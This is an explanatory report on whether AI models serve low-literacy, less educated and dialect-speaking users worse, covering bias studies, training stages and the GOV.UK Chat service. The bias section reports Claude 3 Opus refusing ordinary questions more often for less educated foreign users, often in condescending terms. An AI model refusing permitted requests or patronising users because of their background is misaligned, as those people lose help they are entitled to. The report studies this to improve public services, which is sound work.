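The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, tests the reading of people aged 16 to 65 in its Survey of Adult Skills. Thirty-one countries and regions took part in the latest round. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives the average share of adults at each reading level and describes the texts they can manage.

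| Literacy level | Share of adults | What adults at this level can read |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.9% | Sentences and short, simple paragraphs |
| 1 | 17.1% | One page of up to a few hundred words, with little to distract from the point |
| 2 | 31.4% | A few short pages or a simple website, with some distracting information |
| 3 | 30.9% | Long or dense texts, sometimes from sources that disagree |
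| 4 and 5 | 11.7% | Long, dense texts in which the answer depends on scattered details |

About 26 percent of adults read at Level 1 or below. The share ranges from 10 percent in Japan to 53 percent in Chile. In England it is 18 percent, according to the National Literacy Trust's *What do adult literacy levels mean?* In the United States it is 28 percent, up from 19 percent in 2017, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024). The 2023 survey began counting people who did not know the language well enough to take the test, which may explain part of the rise.

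Level 1 readers can usually find a fact on a page if its wording closely matches their question. A benefits claimant might want to know what happens if her brother moves in. If the answer refers to "a change in household composition", she has to work out that this includes her brother moving in.

Rules with exceptions are harder still. The OECD mentions conditional information only in its description of Level 4, which few adults reach. Adults below that level may still manage some of these rules, since those at Level 2 can consider more than one criterion at a time. But a paragraph of conditions will probably be too hard for many people who read well enough for everyday purposes.

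Answers about benefits also contain amounts and dates. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* finds that 31 percent of adults are at or below Level 1 in literacy, numeracy or both. These adults typically struggle to follow simple instructions or fill in basic forms.

Schooling is only a rough guide to who has low literacy. Among adults who did not finish upper-secondary school, 54 percent have low skills in literacy or numeracy, according to the OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?* Nearly half do not, so testing how a model treats people with little schooling is not the same as testing how well it serves poor readers.

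Some people with low scores are well educated but cannot read the local language. The survey gave a short interview, available in 43 languages, to people who could not take the full test, and 31 percent of them had a post-secondary qualification. Educated people in this position need a translation more than simpler English.

The survey also leaves out everyone over 65. Since 43 percent of people aged 55 to 65 have low skills, compared with 24 percent of those aged 16 to 25, the share among all the adults an agency serves is probably higher than the published figures.

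### Whether a model answers less educated people worse

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested whether information about the user changes a model's answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a short first-person biography before each one. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. They ran each test four times on early 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B.

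The researchers used GPT-4 to write many of the biographies. They asked it for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", and added "and speaks poor English" for some of the users. They adapted other biographies from those of real doctoral students.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate both for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no user biography. On SciQ, Claude was significantly less accurate for less educated users, Llama only for those who were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small decline was not significant. Accuracy fell most for less educated non-native speakers.

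These biographies differed in more than education, so the team also wrote closely matched pairs with the same hobbies, interests and other details. Accuracy on SciQ with these pairs shows how much the effect depended on the model and the user's nationality.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
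| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

When the biography described less education, Claude's accuracy fell by 2.4 points for the American and by 25.5 points for the Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison, but it lost two or three points on SciQ in another test with less educated users. Llama did badly with every biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. Irrelevant text may simply have interfered with its answers.

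Claude also refused less educated foreign users more often. Averaged across both sets of questions, it refused 10.9 percent of their questions, compared with 3.61 percent when there was no biography. The rate for less educated Americans was 3.01 percent, so little schooling alone did not raise it. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2 percent of questions for every group.

The researchers judged 43.7 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote a refusal in which Claude called the terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude also refused some questions on anatomy, women's health and drugs when less educated users from Iran or Russia asked them, although it answered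 the same questions correctly for other people.

The experiment is good evidence that a biography can change a model's answers, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because few people introduce themselves as uneducated before asking a question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that a model asked to write about a "very uneducated" person may also produce a caricature. The questions were multiple choice, and all three models are now obsolete.

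But an agency could easily recreate these conditions by accident. If it gives the model a claimant's file so that the answers fit the case, the file may include the person's schooling and country of birth. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may also have learned these details. An agency can reduce the risk by giving the model only the facts the rule depends on. It can also ask the same questions with different files attached and check whether the answers change.

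### Later tests

Researchers have since tested other models, though none of the following studies repeats the experiment exactly. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected more than 24,000 responses from Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. In some prompts the user stated a race or nationality, and in others the wording suggested it. Saying "I'm Black" made refusals more likely, but writing the request in African American English or Singapore English reduced refusals almost to zero.

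If education works the same way, a model might treat a person who mentions leaving school at 14 differently from one whose writing only suggests it. However, the study did not test education. It also had models complete sentences about race, religion, politics and gender, which are more likely to trigger a refusal than a question about rent.

Models can also be less accurate for more educated users. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) reports that, in a test of decisions about drug safety, GPT-4o was less accurate for highly educated users. A medical version of Llama was more accurate for people with less education than for those with postgraduate degrees. These results and the Llama figures above count against a general rule that models serve educated people better, so an agency has to test the model it intends to use.

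Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, propose a sensible standard for such tests, which is that a model may adapt its wording to the user but should keep the facts the same. They wrote descriptions of users at three reading levels and tested six models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. In their example of the lowest level, the user is a young student who likes learning about famous doctors. An agency would need to describe an adult with a rent problem instead, since a model may reasonably talk to a child differently.

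How people write may matter more than what they reveal about themselves. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate people's real Chinese requests into English of varying quality. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 openly downloadable models and had another model score the responses out of five. To keep the scoring fair, they also gave the scoring model a good translation of the original request.

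Requests in better English got better responses. The researchers rated each request from one to four on five aspects, including content, vocabulary and spelling. For the aspects in their main analysis, each one-level improvement was associated with a response scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher in quality. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effect is the same at every level, someone whose requests rate one on the most influential aspect gets responses 0.42 points (3 × 0.14) worse than someone whose requests rate four, which is about the same loss as using a model one hundredth the size.

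Some of this loss may not reflect unequal treatment. The instructions for the lowest level of content called for vague ideas and little grasp of the topic, which would make a request harder for anyone to answer. Reviewers judged that the translations mostly, but not entirely, kept the original meaning, scoring a sample at 4.13 out of 5. The requests were also for help with writing, such as editing a text or drafting a message, rather than for facts. The automatic judge agreed only moderately with human judges.

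Even so, this is the best evidence that many recent models, including some from 2026, still serve fluent writers better. How fully a person explained the request, along with spelling and punctuation, generally mattered more than grammar or vocabulary. This suggests that an assistant could recover much of what a person left out by asking a question when the request is vague. Zhou and colleagues scored only the first response, so they did not measure how much this would help.

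They also found that responses tended to match the vocabulary and organization of the request. This is bad for someone with low literacy who needs a well-written letter to a landlord. Simply worded answers could help someone who needs to understand a rule, as long as they are well organized.

A model may also give less accurate information about the places where less educated people live. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) reports that the accuracy of information about local venues varied with a neighborhood's education level, among other factors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made up information in 24.3 percent of cases, compared with 35.2 percent for the older GPT-4o mini. The same neighborhoods remained at a disadvantage when the newer model had web search. An agency should therefore supply its own list of offices and advice centers rather than rely on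 the model's training or web search.

### Whether people can use a correct answer

A model can understand a person and still reply in words the person doesn't know. *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026) describes a very small trial of a chatbot. Four participants managed with short, broken English, and one was surprised that the chatbot could "reply a long long thing that is correct". But another participant had trouble with the replies' vocabulary.

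People who know less about a subject may also leave out details that the model needs. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tested a tool that helps patients choose an antidepressant. The tool's top-ranked result was correct 81.9 percent of the time for simulated patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6 percent for those with limited health literacy.

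This 34-point gap is far larger than the one that little education alone produced in Claude's answers to Americans. But the patients were simulated, so the result depends on how well the simulations imitated real people with limited health literacy. It justifies a trial with real patients before anyone uses the tool, but it cannot show how large the gap would be for them.

Differences can also arise when people interpret the answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used an assistant to analyze energy use. Those who understood AI better reached more accurate conclusions, mainly because they were better at judging the assistant's answers. Knowing more about energy made less difference. A utility that offers customers such a tool should therefore check both the accuracy of its figures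 and what customers conclude about their bills.

There is also evidence that assistants help less educated people most. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compares how well a model's voting advice and people's actual votes matched their political views. The predicted improvement was 32 percent larger for people with the least education than for those with the most. Measured against an expert-designed model, the advice was about equally good at every level of education. Less educated voters had more to gain because their actual votes had matched their views less closely.

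By the same reasoning, an agency's assistant could do the most good for people who now understand the agency's letters least, even if it serves them somewhat worse than others. But the voting study calculated what people would gain if they followed the advice. It does not show that they would read, believe and act on it, which is where people with low literacy are most likely to have trouble.

Rewriting text can make it easier to understand, at least for people who already read well. *Helping the Helper* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model reworded older people's questions about technology and younger adults then read both versions. Readers with weaker digital skills gained more understanding from the rewording, with a correlation of −0.33 between skill and improvement. But the median participant scored 4.88 out of 5 for digital literacy, so a "less skilled" reader in this study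 could still be very capable.

Other studies of plain language have the same weakness. *ReLay* (2026), which tested AI summaries of medical information, notes that its participants may have had better health literacy than the general population. More than a third of them used AI every day. An agency that wants to hear from people who struggle to read will probably have to recruit them through adult education classes, advice centers or its own front desks.

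### Asking for plainer answers

The usual suggestion of telling a model to write simply may not fully work, because raters have often favored longer answers and preference training tends to make models write that way. *Classroom AI* (2026) reports that models told to "Answer for 3rd graders" still wrote above that level, and that further training brought them closer to it. Adults with low literacy differ from schoolchildren and may know a great deal about rent and work. Still, the finding shows that an agency has to measure the reading level of the answers rather than assume the model followed its instruction.

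The Flesch-Kincaid formula is a common way to measure it. It estimates the American school grade a reader needs from the length of the sentences and words:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

An invented rule for the benefits claimant shows what the formula can miss. Suppose rent support falls by $90 a month when another adult moves in, unless that adult is a full-time student or gets one of several listed disability benefits. The claimant must report the move within 14 days in every case. A typical answer might read:

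> Your housing support may change if another adult joins your household. In most cases, it goes down by $90 a month for each additional adult, but not if that person is in full-time education or gets a qualifying disability benefit. If anyone joins or leaves your household, you must report it within 14 days, even if your support stays the same.

This has 61 words in three sentences, or 20.3 words per sentence, and 1.79 syllables per word if one counts the numbers as people say them. The formula gives grade 13, the first year of college. A model told to be brief and simple might write this instead:

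> If your brother moves in, you will get $90 less each month. Tell us within 14 days.

The new answer has 17 words and scores at grade 4. It is also wrong for some claimants, because it has lost the exception. If the brother is a full-time student, the claimant might turn him away to avoid losing $1,080 a year that she would never have lost. Exceptions are easy to drop because they take up a lot of words and do not apply to most people. A fuller version keeps more of the rule:

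> Your rent help stays the same if your brother is a full-time student or gets a disability benefit. If not, you will get $90 less each month. Either way, tell us within 14 days that he has moved in.

At 39 words and a grade 6 reading level, this answer is still much easier to read than the original. "Either way" keeps the duty to report the move even when the payment does not change, which a claimant could otherwise miss. But the answer drops the word "qualifying", so if the brother gets a disability benefit that is not on the agency's list, the claimant will expect her full payment and get $90 less.

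An agency that chose among these answers by reading level alone would pick the grade 4 version, which omits the most. It should first check each answer against a list of the rule's conditions, then compare reading levels only among the answers that include them all. The law's general requirement for plain writing does not include that check.

Unlike a printed leaflet, an assistant can also ask about the condition before answering. It could ask whether the brother is a full-time student and, if not, which benefits he gets. If he is a student, it can answer, "Your rent help stays the same. Tell us within 14 days that he has moved in." The claimant then doesn't have to work out which part of the rule applies to her. But each extra question is another chance to misunderstand or give up, and she may not know the name of her brother's benefit. The agency can compare the two approaches by trying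 both with people who read at Level 1 or below and checking what they understood.

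## Whether preference training causes the gaps

New ratings from the public may do little to close a gap that comes from a model's original training text. Suppose a claimant writes "he be staying with me" and the model misinterprets this as a temporary visit. It may then write two answers about her rent that share the mistake, and a rater who speaks the dialect can only pick the better of two wrong answers. But if the model interprets her words correctly and has only learned to write answers that are too long, ratings from people like her could fix the problem.

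The evidence points to more than one cause. Base models already predict some dialects worse than standard English. Tuning has widened a dialect gap, but mostly when developers train a model on example answers, before they use any preference data. Preference training has clearer effects on style and, in some models, on opinions.

### Comparing a model before and after tuning

To test whether preference training causes the gaps, researchers usually ask a base model and its tuned version the same questions from each group. Both versions learned from the same original text, so any change in the gap between groups must come from tuning. These invented accuracy figures show how much the changes can vary.

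| What tuning does | Standard English | Dialect | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a gap | 50% to 60% | 50% to 45% | 0 to 15 |
| Leaves a gap in place | 50% to 70% | 40% to 60% | 10 to 10 |
| Widens a gap while helping everyone | 50% to 80% | 45% to 60% | 5 to 20 |

The model that helps everyone also has the largest gap, but dialect speakers would lose 15 points of accuracy if the agency went back to the base model. Such a model could meet a minimum standard and still fail a comparability test.

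Comparing a base model with the finished model has two weaknesses. Researchers need the version between the two training stages to tell whether supervised training (training on example answers) or preference training changed the gap, but companies often keep that version private. A base model may also do so badly at a task that its accuracy is close to zero for every group, which leaves no room for a large gap.

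### Dialects and languages

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) ran this comparison on nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, including three intermediate versions. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Each model read a conversation up to the point where the human guesser got the word right, then had to guess the word.

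The Mistral base model named about 8 percent of the words in every dialect. Supervised training raised its accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Version after supervised training | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Accuracy rose for every group, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. The preference stage that followed had a much smaller effect. It significantly raised accuracy for American English in one of these two models and made no significant difference in the other.

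In the study, the gap therefore widened because the favored group gained more, and most of the widening came before the preference stage. The study is weak evidence about human raters because GPT-4 supplied the preferences for three of the four finished assistants. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human feedback, but Meta has not released the version from just before that training.

The base model may also have understood Americans better from the start but, at 8 percent, been too poor at the game for this to show. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. Elle measured how well nine base models predicted the text of the same problems in standard English and in African American English. All nine did worse on the dialect. On average, they gave each piece of dialect text about 57 percent of the probability they gave a piece of the standard version. Preference data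 cannot have caused this difference, because the models had not yet been trained on any. However, a model can assign a phrase a low probability and still interpret it correctly.

Elle also tested whether the accuracy gap comes from how language models split text into pieces before processing it. Dialect spellings often break into more pieces than standard ones. When nine tuned models processed text one character at a time instead, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so the splitting does not seem to be the main cause. The gap in reasoning accuracy appeared in every family of models Elle tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

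A model's tuning data is more closely linked to its performance when the differences are between languages. The developers of the assistant Tülu 2 meant to tune it in English, but Ryan and colleagues found that 13.1 percent of its example answers were in other languages. After training on its examples, the model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. Another model, Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9 percent English, became significantly worse in six of the nine languages at finding answers in a passage.

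On that same task, all four assistants scored 0.8 to 12.7 points lower in Bengali than their base models. Only 71 of Tülu 2's roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali. Here tuning seems to have weakened a skill the base model already had. The shortage of Bengali examples is a likely explanation, but it isn't proven, because the released models also differ in other ways.

### Opinions before and after feedback

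Much of the concern that feedback pulls models towards the people who give it comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, then compared the probability each model gave each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

Their score runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for near misses. Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount" on a four-point scale. A model that always chooses "a great deal" is half a step away on average, out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. One that always chooses "not at all" is 2.5 steps away on average and scores 1 − 2.5/3, or 0.17.

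The base models' opinions were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberals and people with high incomes and more education. Santurkar and colleagues noted that this fits what OpenAI had disclosed about InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young graduates. One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, even when the public was divided. Optimization can turn a modest majority among raters into this kind of near-certainty.

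Other results fit the explanation less well. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the pattern of the base models, so feedback does not always cause the shift. All the models, tuned or not, were a poor match for Americans aged 65 and over. InstructGPT's survey of its raters included no one that old, but this cannot explain the poor match in base models, which have no preference training.

Ryan and colleagues found a similar shift between countries, using 245 survey questions. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' answers than to Americans'. Afterwards they were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. The model also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in China and Jordan, but it did not move significantly relative to opinion in Germany or Australia.

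*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested which stage of training changes a model's opinions by training Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Training on one set of example answers raised a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points. Another set barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Developers generally use both sets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

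Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference data changes a model's opinions little after supervised training, because the preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in length, tone or writing style. With one training method, however, the probability of a supportive answer about climate change rose by 27 points during the preference stage. When the team wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization moved opinions much further, especially in the direction supervised training had already favored.

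A benefits assistant rarely needs to express a view on immigration, so the finding about length and style matters more to an agency with users who read poorly.

### How reward models score dialect

Bias in a reward model's scores would be more direct evidence against preference data. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used grammar and pronunciation rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English. On the converted text, the models were on average 4 points less accurate at picking the better answer, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

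A small change in grammar can affect safety. In one example, a reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" Without the "is" and the possessive, it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a number.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching texts in the two varieties. When software had produced the dialect version, all 17 reward models scored the standard version higher. When people had written the dialect version, nine models scored it significantly higher and six scored the standard version significantly higher. Some of the apparent penalty for dialect may therefore be a penalty for unnatural sentences. However, the human-written texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't usually score.

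Elle found a similarly mixed pattern in ten reward models, using the human-written dialect questions from ReDial. On average, the models scored programming problems higher in standard English but logic and planning problems higher in dialect, and the differences were small. These studies give little evidence that reward models consistently penalize African American English, but they show that dialect can change a score when the meaning stays the same, which makes the scores a less reliable guide for training.

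Neither study can show that the problem comes from raters. Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of African American English in preference data may be part of the cause, but they did not test this by training a reward model with more of it.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten families of open models through each stage of tuning and measured how far replies adopted the user's variety of English. On their scale, 0 means not at all and 1 means that replies differ as much as the users' messages do. The base version of one model, OLMo 2 7B, scored 0.171 for British spelling and 0.022 for African American English. The difference existed before tuning, and tuning then made replies more standard for both groups.

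The preference stage still favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American and Singapore English in all ten families, after the researchers adjusted for how likely each reply already was. But they chose this analysis after registering their plans, and their planned analysis gave a clear result in only two families. The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary, so the cause may be the type of feature rather than the speakers' status. Many speakers of African American English prefer a standard reply anyway, so the result is better evidence of how preference training works than of poor service.

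### Whose opinions reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 of the Pew questions. The models matched people with incomes under $30,000, people with less schooling and Southerners better than most other groups. They matched people with postgraduate degrees, people with incomes of at least $100,000 and people aged 65 and over less closely. If raters simply passed on their own views, the models should have agreed most with young graduates.

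The income ranking was much the same in all seven models, but the education ranking varied more. Part of the pattern may also come from the method, because a reward model that gives all the options similar scores will look closest to the most divided groups, whatever they believe. A reward model that matches poorer people's opinions could also still serve them badly by favoring answers that many of them cannot follow.

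The result resembles what Santurkar and colleagues found in base models, which also came closest to people with lower incomes. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so these leanings may come from that model.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether reward models inherit biases from the language models they are built on. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave more weight to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The team then trained new reward models from both starting points on identical preference data. The difference narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons.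 Roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two at that point.

Each human comparison costs a dollar or more, so 100,000 comparisons would cost an agency at least $100,000. The experiment used small models, one-word answers and broad values, so the number of comparisons may be quite different for dialect or plain language. It is still the best direct evidence that the effects of a model's earlier training can persist after training on a large amount of new preference data.

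Kou and colleagues found something similar when they repeated the preference stage of a small model. Less than 1 percent of the prompts in the two preference datasets they checked contained dialect. Adding pairs that rewarded replies in African American or Singapore English had no measurable effect until those pairs made up a third of the data. At that share, all four training runs changed the model's replies, but by different amounts. The model also used some dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English.

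Example answers may teach a missing skill more efficiently than preference training does. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that supervised training on dialect conversations raised two models' accuracy on the paper's own test from 30 percent to about 90 percent. The training and test conversations came from the same system, so real speakers would probably see a smaller improvement. Still, the result suggests later training can make up for some of what the original training text lacked.

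### Other possible causes

A shortage of text can affect any stage of training. The base models' trouble predicting African American English suggests a shortage in the original documents, while the decline in Bengali suggests one in the example answers. An agency can add examples or preference data to an open model, but it can seldom afford to repeat the original training.

Speech recognition is easier to rule in or out as a cause. If a caller gets a wrong answer but the same question, typed correctly, gets a right one, the recognizer is at fault.

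Safety training could explain some refusals. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that it may encourage a model to withhold information from people it might misinform, even when it gives the same information to others. If so, tuning created the gap, since a base model has not learned to refuse requests this way. But developers can teach refusals through example answers, human ratings or written principles, so we can't tell from the refusals alone which method produced them.

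A model may also respond to clues about who the user is. In Elle's 2026 study, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of nine tuned models could tell with at least 99 percent accuracy whether a question was in dialect. The information is therefore available inside the models, but this doesn't show that they use it to treat people differently. Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback did not significantly change GPT-3's associations with African American English, which is stronger evidence of a bias that tuning left in place.

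### What researchers cannot yet separate

Outsiders cannot run the before-and-after test on the leading commercial models without their base and in-between versions. Open models allow it, but their developers often change the examples, the preference data and the training method at the same time. Comparing the released versions can therefore show when a gap changed, but may not show which of those decisions caused the change.

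No published study yet separates the effect of who the raters were from the effect of what developers asked them to judge. To do so, researchers would have to give the same pairs of answers and the same instructions to typical paid raters and to a representative sample of the public, then train a copy of the same model on each set of ratings. They would also have to ask the people in the public sample which answer they could act on, and train a third copy on those judgments. If the first two copies served each group equally well and the third served poor readers better, the instructions would matter more than the choice of raters.

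None of the before-and-after comparisons described here tested whether people who read poorly could use the answers. An agency could start with the two versions of Tülu 3 that Lambert compared, one with preference training and one without. It could give answers from each to adults who read at Level 1 or below and ask them what they would do next.

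## What public deployments show about fixing the service around the model

An agency that runs a commercial model can still improve the service around it. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) has published an unusually full account of how it did this for GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services. Accuracy rose from 76 to 90 percent, although GDS did not retrain the model. But the published results do not separate
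 people who read poorly, speak little English or have a disability from other users, so they are much better evidence about the average user than about the worst-served group.

### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

British government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public. The record for GOV.UK Chat, Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, dates from October 2025, before the public launch. The version it describes ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model.

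The system first searches government guidance. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, of which GDS keeps about 100,000 after removing unsuitable pages and those likely to contain personal data. Software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 shorter passages. A second model turns each passage and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the system can find the passages closest in meaning to the question. It can therefore match the benefits claimant's question about her brother to the relevant British benefit rules, even though they usually call an adult relative in the home a "non-dependant".

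*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes the other parts of the service layer. GDS reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and adjusted the search to favor current and relevant guidance. The model also sorts each message before answering it, a step GDS calls question routing. It might class a message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that published guidance can answer, and it then chooses a matching type of response.

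GOV.UK Chat does not give advice, so this sorting matters. The claimant is asking about a rule when she asks what happens to her rent support if her brother moves in. If she asks whether she should let him move in, the model may treat this as a request for advice, although she needs to know the same rule. GDS wants the assistant to offer people a way forward even when it cannot do what they ask, which in her case should mean stating the rule.

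In October 2021 Singapore's health ministry switched off Ask Jamie, a virtual assistant on many government websites, after it missorted a question about a daughter with Covid-19 and answered with advice on safe sex. Today's language models are much less likely to make that mistake, but they can still answer a different question from the one a person meant to ask.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) added clarifying questions to GOV.UK Chat after its first public pilot, which ran on the web. Some people had phrased questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Clarifying questions may be the most useful feature for people who write poorly, because the questions can draw out details they omitted.

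The model's instructions tell it to use only GOV.UK guidance, follow the site's writing style and cite the pages it uses. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer and directs the user to the most relevant page.

Two sets of filters surround the model. The first blocks inappropriate questions, and the second uses another model to check each finished answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice. During the pilots, people tried 508 times to trick the assistant into giving an inappropriate answer, and GDS reports that none succeeded. If future attempts are similar, the true success rate is probably below about 0.6 percent (3 divided by 508). GDS does not report how many legitimate questions the filters blocked by mistake. An agency needs both numbers because a stricter filter can stop more misuse but also turn away more people who need help.

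One check that protects privacy could also cause trouble for the people who need the most help. As GDS described in October 2025, the system rejects any question that contains what looks like a phone number, email address or payment card number, and notifies the user. But someone who cannot follow an official letter may well copy it into the chat, and such letters usually include the office's own phone number. A confident user would delete the number and try again, but others might conclude that the assistant cannot help with letters.

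With all these steps, answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and testers were more satisfied when GDS simulated a faster service. GDS could show the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would have to redesign some of its filters, since one checks the answer before anyone sees it.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Subject experts and automated tools judged GOV.UK Chat's answers, and the assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published content. GDS explains that inaccurate answers often covered some parts of a question and missed others. A test this strict suits a benefits agency, which should fail an answer that told the claimant she would lose $90 a month but left out the exception for full-time students.

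GDS credits the rise from 76 to 90 percent to both its data scientists and better models. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) and the discussion below it record that the first experiment, in 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Later versions used Claude. The service layer therefore accounts for only part of the 14-point rise. GDS could measure that part by running the old model in the new service layer. If the old model scored 84 percent there, for example, the service layer would account for about 8 points and the newer model for the other 6.

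Another GDS result is better evidence that the service layer helps. On questions about government, GOV.UK Chat scored higher than widely used consumer assistants, which also run on capable models. GDS does not name those assistants or give their scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The assistant now answers 88 percent of in-scope questions, meaning those that government guidance covers. If the 90 percent accuracy applies to the questions it answers, the share of in-scope questions that get an accurate answer is:

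0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79

Of every 100 such questions, 12 get no answer, about 9 get an inaccurate one and about 79 get an accurate one. Questions from people who explain themselves poorly are probably overrepresented among the 12, since unclear wording was one reason the assistant failed to answer in the web pilot.

The 88 percent excludes questions outside the guidance. In the later app pilot, people asked 2,670 questions, and GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 that were in scope. GDS does not say whether the other half were out of scope or just not reviewed. If they were all out of scope, the assistant answered only about 44 percent of all questions. Some of the rest may have been greetings or jokes, but a person with a real problem that the guidance doesn't cover still needs help.

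GDS judged each version of the system on six criteria: whether its answers followed the guidance, addressed the question, were accurate, were complete, stayed consistent, and avoided content that could embarrass the government. A change had to improve at least one criterion without making the others worse. No criterion covered whether readers understood the answers, so a change that made answers more complete but harder to read could pass.

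GDS's user research came closer to measuring this. In the web pilot, 99 people each attempted five timed tasks, and 15 others kept diaries for a week. Participants told GDS that the answers were clear and helped them decide what to do next. Earlier research, which GDS summarizes in its official record, found the assistant faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but about the same as using the site's search box. So people who could search well and read the page they found gained less from the assistant than people who got lost in the menus.

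### Who tested it

The three main trials of GOV.UK Chat with the public differed greatly in size.

| Trial | Users | Questions asked | Survey responses | Found it useful | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not given | 157 | Nearly 70% | Just under 65% |
| Web pilot | 10,136 | 23,838 | 576 | Not given | Not given |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 45 | 73% | 64% |

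The latest approval figures seem to come from very few people, since GDS reports only 45 survey responses in the app pilot. GDS does not say how many people gave each answer, but the published figures of 73 percent who found the assistant useful and 64 percent who were satisfied match 33 and 29 of the 45 responses. If these inferred counts are right, the 95 percent intervals are about 59 to 84 percent for usefulness and about 50 to 77 percent for satisfaction.

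Those intervals account only for chance. Only 45 of the 641 testers (7 percent) responded, and people who had given up on the assistant had little reason to fill in a survey about it. The testers were also unusual. They joined through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying unreleased iPhone apps, so they all had iPhones and were willing to install unfinished software. Rogers would probably have called them early adopters.

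Even a representative group of 45 would reveal almost nothing about poor readers. About 18 percent of adults in England read at Level 1 or below, so the group would include about 8 of them. If 6 of those 8 found the assistant useful, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of poor readers who find it useful would run from about 41 to 93 percent.

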